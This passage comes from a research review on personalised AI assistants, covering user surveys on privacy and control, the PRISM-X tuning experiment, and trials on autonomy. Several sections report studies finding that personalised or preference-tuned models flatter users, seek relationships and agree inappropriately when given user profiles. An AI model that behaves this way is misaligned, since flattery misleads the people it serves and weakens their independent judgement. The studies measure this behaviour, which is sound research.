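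The percentages are shares of questions, not of people. Out of 60 questions, Black participants wanted race taken into account in about ten and White participants in about seven. Women wanted gender taken into account in about 14, and men in about 12. The groups differed much more in how much they worried about "being stereotyped based on your race, gender, or age", which is different from worrying about privacy or loss of control.

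The question about generic answers was leading. It began by telling people that internet users tend to be "more educated, suburban, wealthy, and Asian or White", and that answers without personalisation might be aimed at this mainstream user. This gave Black participants who had never worried about generic answers a reason to, so the 1.4-point gap between Black and White participants may be too large. The other two rows don't have this problem, because those questions came earlier.

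A more basic problem is that these group averages can't show whether any individual is in a double bind. The averages could look the same if half of the Black participants wanted more personalisation by race and had no fear of stereotyping, while the other half feared stereotyping and wanted none. Neither half would be in a bind, because they would want different settings. Many people probably do feel both ways, since someone who wants a barber's advice for her own hair may well dread being told what Black women like, but showing this would require comparing each person's two answers.

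The groups also behaved alike when they had less choice. Wang and colleagues asked whether people would switch on four forms of personalisation in which the chatbot decided which characteristics to use. The forms were based on explicit instructions, chat history, search history, or whatever the company knew about the user. More than half of every group would have switched on each form, and the rates barely differed between groups. A company that looked only at its settings data would conclude that Black and White users felt the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that privacy concerns, the drawback all groups mentioned most, may have outweighed the concerns on which the groups differ.

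The chatbot's face also affected how much personalisation people wanted. Participants saw a White woman called Kate, a Black woman called Imani, or no face. They wanted personalisation for 43.5% of questions with Kate and 40.6% with Imani. Both Black and White participants wanted their race considered more often when the chatbot seemed to be of a different race. Perhaps they took the face as a sign of who the company had built the chatbot for, and wanted it to adjust if that was someone else.

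The trade-off is hardest when the only control is an on/off switch. A user could avoid much of it if she could let her race affect advice about haircuts but not about credit cards. Wang and colleagues doubt that finer controls would help most people, because managing them takes more attention than users can spare, and 68% of the ChatGPT users in their field study hadn't known that the memory feature existed.

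### Which data, and which company

People distinguish sharply between kinds of data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they would let a chatbot access in exchange for more personalised answers, and then for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

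| "I would be willing to give access to my..." | For more personalised answers | For the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Sensitivity can't explain this order, because the same people rated their chatbot conversations as more sensitive than their emails. A likelier reason is that the chatbot already has the conversations, so letting it use them again feels like a smaller step than giving it access to an inbox full of messages from other people, who never agreed to this use. If so, assistants that connect to email and calendars need the kind of access that people are least inclined to give.

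Tran and colleagues also had each participant judge 30 short scenarios about sharing their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had been asked, and whether identifying details had been removed. On average, participants considered the sharing inappropriate, rating its appropriateness 37.6 out of 100. Ratings fell by about four points if nobody had told the user, and by two if identifying details stayed in. Ratings did not detectably differ between hospitals and insurers as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes.

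This is surprising because Monteiro and colleagues' participants were far less comfortable with advertisers using conclusions drawn about them than with the AI platform doing so. But in Tran and colleagues' scenarios, the conversations had always gone to somebody else. People may care most about whether information leaves the service where they typed it, and much less about where it goes next. Participants may also have stopped noticing some of the details, because thirty paragraphs with seven changing details each are tiring to read.

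Tran and colleagues emphasise informed consent, but their experiment shows only that people dislike secrecy. It does not establish how much they value having a say. Participants rated sharing about the same whether the company had asked them in advance or had just told them that it had collected the data, and rated it worse only when the company said nothing. The scenarios also left out how the user had replied when asked.

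People's trust and sense of control can also depend on who runs the services connected to a chatbot. *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2026) reports two scenario-based surveys with 486 participants and follow-up interviews with 16. It compares first-party ecosystems, in which one company runs both the chatbot and the services around it, as Google does with Gemini, with third-party ones such as ChatGPT's, which connect the chatbot to other companies' services. Participants sometimes trusted third-party ecosystems more with personalisation, but felt more in control in first-party ones when data went to outsiders.

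These answers concern different worries, so they need not conflict. Personalisation makes people worry about how much one company can piece together about them. Google may already have someone's searches, emails and location, while people tend to have a simpler picture of what a third-party chatbot does and so trust it more. With outside sharing, they worry about losing track of their data. A user of a first-party service knows which company to go to, but data that passes between several companies may be subject to several sets of settings. The nurse could reasonably prefer ChatGPT for recipes and still feel she had a better chance of getting her data back from Google.

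Giving an assistant less personal information doesn't necessarily make people less willing to use it. In Zhang and colleagues' group-chat experiment, compared with an agent that had all their personal information, people were more willing to use one that had none of it (by 0.97 points) and one that had everything except the items they had marked as private (by 1.10 points). The agent without the private items could still personalise its messages, so participants did not have to choose between a useful agent and a discreet one. Some of the apparent conflict between control and usefulness comes from letting people choose only between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

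### What polls show about control

The participants in these studies were mostly online crowdworkers who already used chatbots. Polls reach a wider public but use vaguer questions. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, a majority of Americans said in 2025 that they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. An article about the survey, *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, reports that the figure was 57% and that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used.

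Those answers may not be about assistants. Someone who is content with ChatGPT might have been thinking of the software that sorted their job application, over which they have no control. "Whether" and "how" are also different complaints, because someone who can't avoid AI wants a way to opt out, while someone who can't adjust it wants better settings.

Poll respondents can also say they want more control without having to give anything up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) begins with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power. Nearly all of them would presumably say yes to more control, so it would be more informative to ask how many seconds a lap they would give up for it.

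### Putting a price on control

Suppose the nurse and a colleague both rate two assistants. The first reads all their old chats, and both women give it 80 for usefulness and 55 for control. The second uses only written instructions, and both give it 70 for usefulness and 75 for control. The nurse picks the second assistant and her colleague picks the first, even though their ratings, and therefore any averages of them, are identical.

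Both are being consistent. The second assistant offers 20 more points of control for 10 fewer points of usefulness, so it is better for anyone who values a point of control at more than half a point of usefulness. The ratings don't show how much each person values control relative to usefulness. A forced choice shows that the nurse is above that threshold and her colleague is below it, but not by how much. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make the same criticism of the paired comparisons that companies use to train models, because these record which answer someone preferred but not how strongly.

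Researchers can use price to measure how strongly people prefer one assistant over another. For example, they could offer 100 people the same two assistants and vary how much more they charge each month for the one that doesn't use old chats.

| Extra monthly cost | People who choose it |
|---|---|
| £0 | 60 |
| £2 | 35 |
| £5 | 20 |
| £10 | 5 |

Forty people don't want to keep their chats private, even at no extra cost. Another 25 would pay something for it, but less than £2, while 20 would pay £5 or more. A poll would have found only that 60% preferred to keep their chats private. An average price would also mislead, because it would describe neither the 40 who would pay nothing nor the five who would pay at least £10.

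The hypothetical $200 subscription that Tran and colleagues offered doesn't show what price people put on their data. The study never varied the subscription's value. Some 72% of participants used free accounts and only 2% had the $200 plan, so the subscription was probably worth far less than $200 to most of them. The offer raised average willingness to share email by only eight points, but answers became much more spread out, which suggests that a minority found it tempting while most were unmoved.

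In their field study, Wang and colleagues asked the 238 ChatGPT users with saved memories to share those memories with the researchers, and offered 40 cents to a randomly chosen half. Of those offered payment, 44% agreed, compared with 21% of the others. Wang and colleagues see this as an example of the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but give it up for very little.

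The same figures give a rough idea of how much people wanted to be paid for sharing their memories. About a fifth would share them for nothing, and a further 23% wanted something but would accept 40 cents, which was two minutes' pay at the study's rate of $12 an hour. The remaining 56% wanted more than that, and might have refused any sum. Those who accepted weren't necessarily careless, since they had just read what they were sharing, and the university researchers receiving it had promised not to publish anything that identified them. They might have asked an advertiser for much more.

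A similar experiment could test the double bind. Researchers could offer each person a generic assistant, one that decides when to use their race and gender, and one that uses them only for subjects the person has chosen. Somebody in the bind should dislike the first two and pay a good deal for the third. If Black users and women would pay more for it than White users and men, the difference would show how much worse the bind is for them. The researchers would have to allow for income, because a group with less money could offer less even if it minded the bind more.

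## When people use personalised models, do they prefer the methods they say leave them in control?

People can weigh control when choosing an assistant only if they know which one offers more of it. Kirk and colleagues withheld that information in the PRISM-X experiment, where 530 participants talked to four models under labels such as "Model A" and judged the answers without knowing what information each model had. The most popular model had learned from participants' own ratings, one of the two methods they later said would leave them most in control. But most of its advantage came from training on everybody's ratings together, and it stored what it had learned about each person in a form that nobody can read.

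### Four models and four conversations

The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Two others were versions of it that Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned on the pooled ratings from the original study, one of which also had soft tokens for each person. The fourth model had no extra training, only a prompt with personal information. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each participant either the demographic prompt or the richer one with written preferences and GPT-4o's profile, on either the 8-billion-weight Llama or a larger one with 70 billion weights.

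Each participant had four conversations: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial where they lived, and one about their emotional wellbeing. The original study had not covered emotional wellbeing, so that conversation tested whether the results carried over to a new subject. In each conversation, participants typed an opening message, saw the four models' replies side by side, and picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"), and said what they would pay for each.

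### How a model learns from one person's ratings

Suppose the nurse had taken part in the original study and scored a four-line recipe above a two-page one. Individual tuning turns these scores into a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The training method, P-DPO (personalised direct preference optimisation), uses many such pairs to adjust the model's weights and the nurse's soft tokens at the same time.

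Her soft tokens, e, come from a simple formula:

e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

V₁ to V₁₀ are the ten components that all users share, each ten tokens long. The numbers w₁ to w₁₀ determine how much of each component goes into her mixture. These ten numbers are all that the system stores about her alone.

For each pair, the software calculates how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer:

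m(u) = log [π(y₁ given x, u) ÷ π₀(y₁ given x)] − log [π(y₂ given x, u) ÷ π₀(y₂ given x)]

It then calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

loss = −[α × log σ(β × m(u)) + (1 − α) × log σ(β × m(u₀))]

- x is the question, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one.
- u stands for the nurse, and puts her soft tokens in front of the question. u₀ stands for a generic user with a generic set of tokens.
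- π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave it.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1: σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.
- β controls how far the model may drift from the original. A higher value keeps it closer. Kirk and colleagues used 0.5.
- α divides the effort between fitting the nurse and fitting people in general. Kirk and colleagues set this to 0.5 as well, an even split.

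If training has changed nothing, m is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the nurse's part of the loss is 0.69 before weighting. If training then doubles the probability of the short recipe and halves that of the long one, m rises to 1.39, β × m is 0.69, σ(β × m) is 0.67 and her part of the loss falls to 0.41. The second half of the formula repeats the calculation with the generic tokens, so her choice also trains the model on what to offer a user it doesn't know. If most raters prefer long recipes, the generic tokens will favour long ones, but her own tokens can still favour short ones. The pooled model uses the same calculation without any user tokens.

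### What participants preferred

If participants had picked at random, each model would have received 25% of the first choices.

| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating, compared with generic | Same, allowing for length | Weekly bid, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
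| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −$0.22 |

The individually tuned model was rated only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, so pooled training alone provided about three-quarters of the individually tuned model's advantage over the generic one. According to a statistical model of the rankings, people would rank the individually tuned model above the pooled one 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

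The bids gave a similar result. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, and were told they would get it at cost price if their bid covered the cost. Bidding low could lose them the subscription but could not make it cheaper, so it was in their interest to bid truthfully. The average bid was $2.96, and the individual tokens added about ten cents. But no subscriptions were available, and the bids reflected only how much participants valued the answers, because they did not know which model left them in control.

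Participants preferred the tuned models partly because they wrote longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, although all were told to keep to about 50 words. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57%. Controlling for length removes a little over 40% of the tuned models' rating advantage. This may overcorrect, since longer replies can also contain more useful content.

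Kirk and colleagues conclude that adding personal information to the prompt made the answers worse, but the breakdown by model size makes this doubtful. With personal information in the prompt, the small Llama was rated only about one point below the generic model, while the larger Llama was rated about seven points below it. The experiment did not test the larger model without that information, so it may not explain the larger model's lower ratings. Perhaps the larger model was rated lower because it kept more strictly to the word limit. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they had not optimised their prompts and that prompting probably works better on leading models, which are far more capable than either Llama.

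### Judging answers without knowing the method

Kirk and colleagues note that the winning model is consistent with their survey results, because it learned from ratings people gave deliberately. But people judged methods in the survey and answers in the experiment, so someone might like the individually tuned model's replies and still reject it after learning that it kept an unreadable record of their tastes.

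Participants were also bad at telling which models were personalised. Although 71% said they could tell the models apart, in 79% of trials they called the reply they liked most the most personalised. They called the pooled model the most personalised more often than the generic model, although the pooled model had no information about who was using it. They chose the prompted model less often, although it had at least their age and gender. The nurse therefore can't tell from how well an answer suits her whether the assistant has used her information.

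These results give companies only a weak reason to prefer unreadable soft tokens to readable profiles. The prompted model came last even though GPT-4o's profiles drew on the same ratings, but the individually tuned model also benefited from everyone else's ratings, which the prompted model did not. The gap between the two tuned models is a better measure of what the tokens themselves contribute, and it is so small that most users could give up their tokens and barely notice.

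The obvious alternative would be to give the pooled model the user's own written instructions. Kirk and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test written instructions by themselves, although participants thought that method would leave them most in control. The only prompt that included the instructions also contained demographics and GPT-4o's profile.

### What the training amplified

Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user too much), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (such as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher on how specific their answers were.

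Among replies of equal length, a one-point increase in specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes that tuning produced suggests that greater specificity added about 2.2 points to the tuned models' ratings and greater sycophancy about 1.1. People would presumably endorse most of this improvement, though some of it seems to come from sycophancy. Sycophancy was also modest, averaging 3.1 out of 10 even for the individually tuned model.

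Still, few people would ask for flattery. When participants in the original study wrote instructions, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. The models learned something different from their ratings, because a slider records how much someone liked an answer but not why. The nurse may give a reply a high score for its clear advice, but if the reply also called her question excellent, the model may learn to flatter her too. Rating is an active method, but she controls only the score, not what the model learns from it.

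The effect can also build up within a conversation. When participants became more flattering towards a tuned model, its next reply tended to be slightly more flattering too, and the reverse also held. The conversations were short and participants rated them straight afterwards, so the ratings can't show whether anyone would tire of the flattery. A longer Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (2026), had 992 people ask either personalised or ordinary models for advice every day, but only for five days.

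### Stable instructions and the answers people reward

PRISM-X suggests that written instructions last fairly well, which weakens the argument for relying on behaviour because instructions go out of date. About 22 months after writing their instructions, 92% of participants still agreed with them, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for guidance tailored to the user, which rose from 42% to 50%.

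When invited to edit their instructions, 46.8% of participants did, so at least 206 people must have both agreed with the old version and changed it. They could do both because some edits only corrected the wording, while others added an exception to a rule or made it depend on the topic or audience. People seem to have fairly settled views about how an assistant should behave, and to improve the details when shown what they wrote.

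Those views may not match what people reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this in the original PRISM data, where 1,396 people had said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness before they rated 29,347 replies. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings, though the survey had not asked about it. Among replies to the same question, a typical increase in length (one standard deviation) went with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100.

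People who said they valued a quality did not clearly favour replies with the features that Chen and colleagues had picked to represent it, such as names and numbers for factuality. But they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. A company can therefore learn something about what people will like from what they say they value. The difficulty is working out which features of a text make people think it has the quality they value.

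Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. By extrapolation, someone who asked for this every time would hardly reward length at all. The nurse's "keep it short" is therefore a better guide to her ratings than a statement that she values clarity. But ratings from a handful of conversations give little information about the individual. Adding personal information improved Chen and colleagues' predictions of which reply someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. This fits the tiny gap between the two tuned models in PRISM-X.

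### How well people can explain their choices

Suppose the nurse tells her assistant to offer help with urgent emails. She may be wrong about which emails she wants help with. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of invented work emails and asked which they would rather have an AI help them answer. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine.

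Across 750 comparisons, effort best predicted what people chose. It had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly people preferred help, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted all four factors equally (58.9%). A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

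Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong. Participants ranked effort just behind urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. The rule that was supposed to reflect their rankings turned this near-tie into weights of 30% for effort and 40% for urgency. The behavioural rule also had an unfair advantage, because its weights came from the same 750 comparisons. The study does show that people credited urgency with an influence it didn't have. They mentioned it in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their comments afterwards. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds like a more professional reason for wanting help than avoiding hard work.

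Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a fairer test, in which people wrote their own instructions and had money at stake. They asked 267 Americans to choose between lotteries 13 times, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants later made those choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 65% of these later choices with no information about the person, 71% with the person's instructions, and 74% with their earlier choices.

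The difference arose mostly because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions based on someone's earlier choices, its accuracy was 73%. A good enough writer can therefore express in plain text nearly everything useful that the choices revealed. Instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote for its own use did no better than those people wrote themselves.

Ellis and Huang also let participants decide whether the agent should use their instructions or their past choices. When one method was more accurate, 56% chose it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People can want control over how an assistant learns about them without knowing which method would work best for them.

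### Whether choices or considered judgements should count for more

Both experiments score instructions by how well they predict choices, so a mismatch always counts against the instructions. This is reasonable for lotteries, but Ellis and Huang acknowledge that such scoring becomes harder when people are impatient or want to make a good impression, because their true preferences may then be unclear.

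It is also unclear what an instruction is meant to do. "I like short recipes" is partly a prediction, which the nurse's later ratings can prove wrong. With "When I ask about my career, give me the case for and against", she is deciding how the assistant should treat her. She may well rate the resulting answer lower than a reassuring one and still want it, just as people who set limits on their phone use expect to be annoyed by them. A study that measured only how well instructions predict ratings would count hers as a mistake.

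The right response to a mismatch therefore depends on its cause. If the nurse asks for short recipes but keeps scoring detailed ones higher, she may not have realised how much she likes having each step spelled out, and would happily change the instruction. If she asks for blunt advice but scores flattery higher, she may want to keep the instruction because she knows she has this tendency. The assistant can't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone, but she probably could if it showed her the pattern.

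People's choices are also less consistent than the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. In PRISM-X, people ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of trials, although they gave both judgements after the same conversation. Their behaviour during the chat matched their stated favourite much less often. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. This counts against Lai and colleagues' advice that assistants should learn from how people use them instead of from settings pages. They also warn that doing this without transparency risks manipulating users' trust, and they recommend showing people what their behaviour reveals.

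A sensible way to follow that recommendation is for the assistant to suggest an instruction based on the user's choices and let the user decide whether to adopt it. The assistant could write, "You seem to prefer longer answers to medical questions. Should I keep doing that?" Ellis and Huang's results suggest that putting the pattern into words need not lose much accuracy, although their participants could not approve or correct what Claude wrote. Asking about everything would be tiresome, so for matters like bullet points the assistant could simply follow the user's ratings. But where people have reason to distrust their own reactions, as with flattery or late-night career advice, their considered instruction should take priority until they change it.

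The choice of model may determine whether an assistant follows a user's instructions or their past choices. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The nurse's written request for blunt advice might therefore count for more in one company's assistant than in another's, and she would not learn this from the settings page.

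## Does personalisation make people less independent in what they believe and decide?

Suppose the nurse's assistant gives her habits more weight than her instructions and keeps reassuring her. She may rate its answers highly, as PRISM-X participants did with models that had become slightly more flattering, but her ratings wouldn't show whether she still makes up her own mind. To find out, researchers need to give some people a personalised assistant and others an ordinary one, then compare what they believe and decide. Many experiments of this kind last only a few minutes, but Google DeepMind's trial, published in September 2026, lasted five days.

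### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about a topic the researchers set, such as boundaries with someone who drains their energy, or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the chatbot. The ordinary version started afresh every day. The memory-based version received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey-based version received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics and recent life.

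The researchers instructed both personalised versions to work personal details into their answers without mentioning the summary. Participants still rated these versions as much more personalised than the ordinary one. If personalisation had little effect, that wasn't because participants failed to notice it.

Before the trial, the researchers registered plans to test whether personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot, accept bad suggestions, reveal more about themselves, become more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice, or regret what they had shared. They also explored many other outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few of those would probably look significant by chance. The table shows how each personalised version differed from the ordinary one, with approximate 95% confidence intervals based on the published standard errors.

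| Outcome | Registered in advance? | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (1–7, five-day average) | Yes | +0.03 (−0.23 to 0.28) | +0.06 (−0.20 to 0.32) |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | Yes | +0.12 (−0.27 to 0.51) | +0.17 (−0.22 to 0.56) |
| Regret about sharing (1–7) | Yes | +0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) | +0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) |
| Plausible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | No | +0.48 (0.06 to 0.90) | +0.28 (−0.15 to 0.71) |
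| Willingness to act on the advice, day one (1–7) | No | −0.34 (−0.56 to −0.12) | −0.39 (−0.63 to −0.15) |
| Self-efficacy (1–5) | No | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) |

The trial detected no effect on closeness, impossible suggestions or regret. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went by, so repeated use mattered more for these outcomes than personalisation did.

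On the last day, the researchers tested whether participants would copy bad suggestions. Participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and were promised 10 cents for each use that would work and a $2 bonus if all of them did. They could copy from a list of 20 suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The confidence intervals rule out an average increase of much more than half an impossible suggestion copied per participant.

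That is only mildly reassuring. Everyone saw the same prewritten list, so the chatbot could not use what it had learned about a person to make the suggestions more convincing to them. At least one of the "impossible" uses is also possible, since a magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle. And people who know that a paperclip won't slice bread might still take bad advice about a family member.

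On average, the memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group. This difference is small (d = 0.17, or 17% of a standard deviation). It also isn't evidence of lost independence, because copying a suggestion that worked was a sensible way to earn 10 cents.

Self-efficacy is closer to what autonomy requires. The researchers measured it with statements such as "I am able to solve most problems on my own" and found no change. But these statements measure confidence, and the nurse could become more confident after months of reassurance without getting better at deciding for herself.

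One registered comparison did show a clear difference. At the end of the trial, people in the control group were 0.66 points less comfortable asking an expert for personal advice than asking the chatbot, after adjusting for how they had felt at the start. This gap was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group. The researchers conclude that the ordinary and memory-based versions made people less comfortable turning to other people, while the survey-based version did not, perhaps because it seemed more like a machine.

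This possibility is important, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A gap between experts and chatbots can open because people come to view experts less favourably or chatbots more favourably. The question also changed from being about chatbots such as ChatGPT to being about the one people had just used for five days. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show what five days of thinking about one's relationships would have done by itself.

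### A difference before there was anything to remember

After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built up rapport. That can't explain the result in the memory group, because on day one there were no earlier conversations to summarise, so the chatbot had no more information about these people than the ordinary version had.

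The researchers told both personalised versions, but not the ordinary one, to give very few generic answers, draw on varied personal details, and match the user's tone and emotional intensity. A model told to personalise but given no information about the user may have given advice that sounded presumptuous or oddly specific. Since willingness to act fell by almost the same amount in the survey group, the instructions could explain most of the drop there too.

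The same problem affects every other comparison with the control group, because each one mixes the effect of having personal information with the effect of being told to use it. A better control would have had the same instructions and an empty summary throughout.

Willingness to act on advice then rose in every group, and by day five the survey group had closed about half of its initial gap. An automated count of personal disclosures rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group's members didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate. The difference in the overall average, 3.3 disclosures against 3.0, narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, memory encourages people to disclose more of the personal information it uses, and they may not notice.

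### Advisers and debaters

Trials with people reveal little about how personal information changes a model's answers. Researchers can study this more directly by giving a model the same question with and without a user profile. Kelley and Riedl (2026) did this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, using nine models and 500 invented profiles that combined details such as age, education and personality.

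One test used 250 requests for personal advice from Reddit, each cut down to its central question. Every model answered each question twice, once without a profile and once with a randomly chosen one. GPT-4o mini then compared the two answers and picked the one that, for example, accepted the user's view of the problem more readily. If profiles made no difference, it would pick the personalised answer half the time.

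| Task | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Judging whether the user was at fault | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Debating a topic | – | – | 70.4% |

When models giving advice had a profile, they became warmer and more tentative, but they also questioned the user's view of the problem more often. In the debates, a model argued for one side and then received a message from a user who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. Having a profile made the model more open to the user's position. In a check with one model, demographic details alone caused this shift, while neutral text had no effect.

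Kelley and Riedl's explanation is that the task gives the model a role, and personal information strengthens whatever behaviour suits that role. An adviser's job is to diagnose, and a profile supplies material for that. A debating partner is more like a peer who wants to get along with the other person, so a profile makes the model more accommodating in that role. The idea comes from the distinction in social psychology between agreeing with people because they seem to know better and agreeing with them to be liked.

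This is plausible, but they did not vary the role while keeping the question the same. They also class judging fault as advisory, yet profiles did not affect how far models accepted the user's view on those questions. The results may differ because the fault questions included a description of the situation, while the advice questions came without their backstory, so the profile was the only thing a model could use to question the user's account.

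Questioning the user's view isn't always good for their autonomy, either. If the nurse asks whether to apply for the ward manager's job and her profile includes a note that she worries a lot, the model may reply that the real issue is her anxiety. The test would count this as independence, even though the reply moves away from her question about the job.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round arguments in which one model played both sides. Giving the defending side a profile of its opponent did not make it significantly more likely to switch sides. When the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, the odds of a switch more than doubled. In a similar test about advice, where the user's immediate preference conflicted with a long-term goal, such arguments multiplied the odds of siding with the preference by about 4.6.

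The nurse might get a similar result by insisting late at night that she knows from experience how badly she copes with responsibility. But sometimes the model should change its position. A runner who says that hard training injured her last year has given a good reason to slow down. A test that counts every change of position as a failure can't distinguish her from someone making excuses.

### When agreement is a mistake

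In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) avoid this problem by counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They created 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user, and used an automated grader to judge whether the model's response was sycophantic. The grader matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

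The researchers looked for the source of sycophancy at three stages, beginning with the human ratings that companies use to train models. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with claims that deserved it. This weakens the common explanation that models flatter people because raters reward flattery.

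At the next stage, an AI judge scores answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Some guides equated the value with agreement. The supportiveness guide, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on these guides agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of messages, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

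Personalisation had the largest effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so a model can evidently be given a user's profile without becoming much more agreeable. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the rise shrank to 2.4 points.

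Kelley and Riedl attached profiles to questions at random, whereas a real assistant's memory describes the person who is asking. Given the result for other people's profiles, their advice test may make personalised advisers look more independent than they would be in practice. The Meta test probably has the opposite bias, since its messages were written to suit the profiles and to invite agreement. It shows how models behave under pressure but doesn't measure how often they give in during ordinary use.

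Both studies measured answers to invented users, not changes in real ones. Kelley and Riedl cite research in which sycophantic answers left people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Together, these findings suggest that an assistant with a profile of the nurse could make her more stubborn in a quarrel with a colleague. But neither study tested both steps with the same assistant and the same people.

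### Trusting an assistant that agrees

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, did measure changes in people. They had 1,000 people in Britain talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They instructed GPT-5, at random, to argue for or against the topic and to come across as an extrovert or an introvert.

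Matching the model's personality to the user's brought no benefit, and introverts liked the introverted version less than extroverts did. Matching the user's opinion mattered more. The more strongly people supported a proposal beforehand, the more they trusted a model that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29) and the more persuasive they found the model (0.27). Opponents showed the same pattern with a model that argued against the proposal.

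But people's opinions moved more after a conversation with a model that disagreed with them, and these were not the models they called persuasive. The correlations here were weaker, at 0.19 for the model arguing in favour and 0.10 for the one arguing against. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on their donations.

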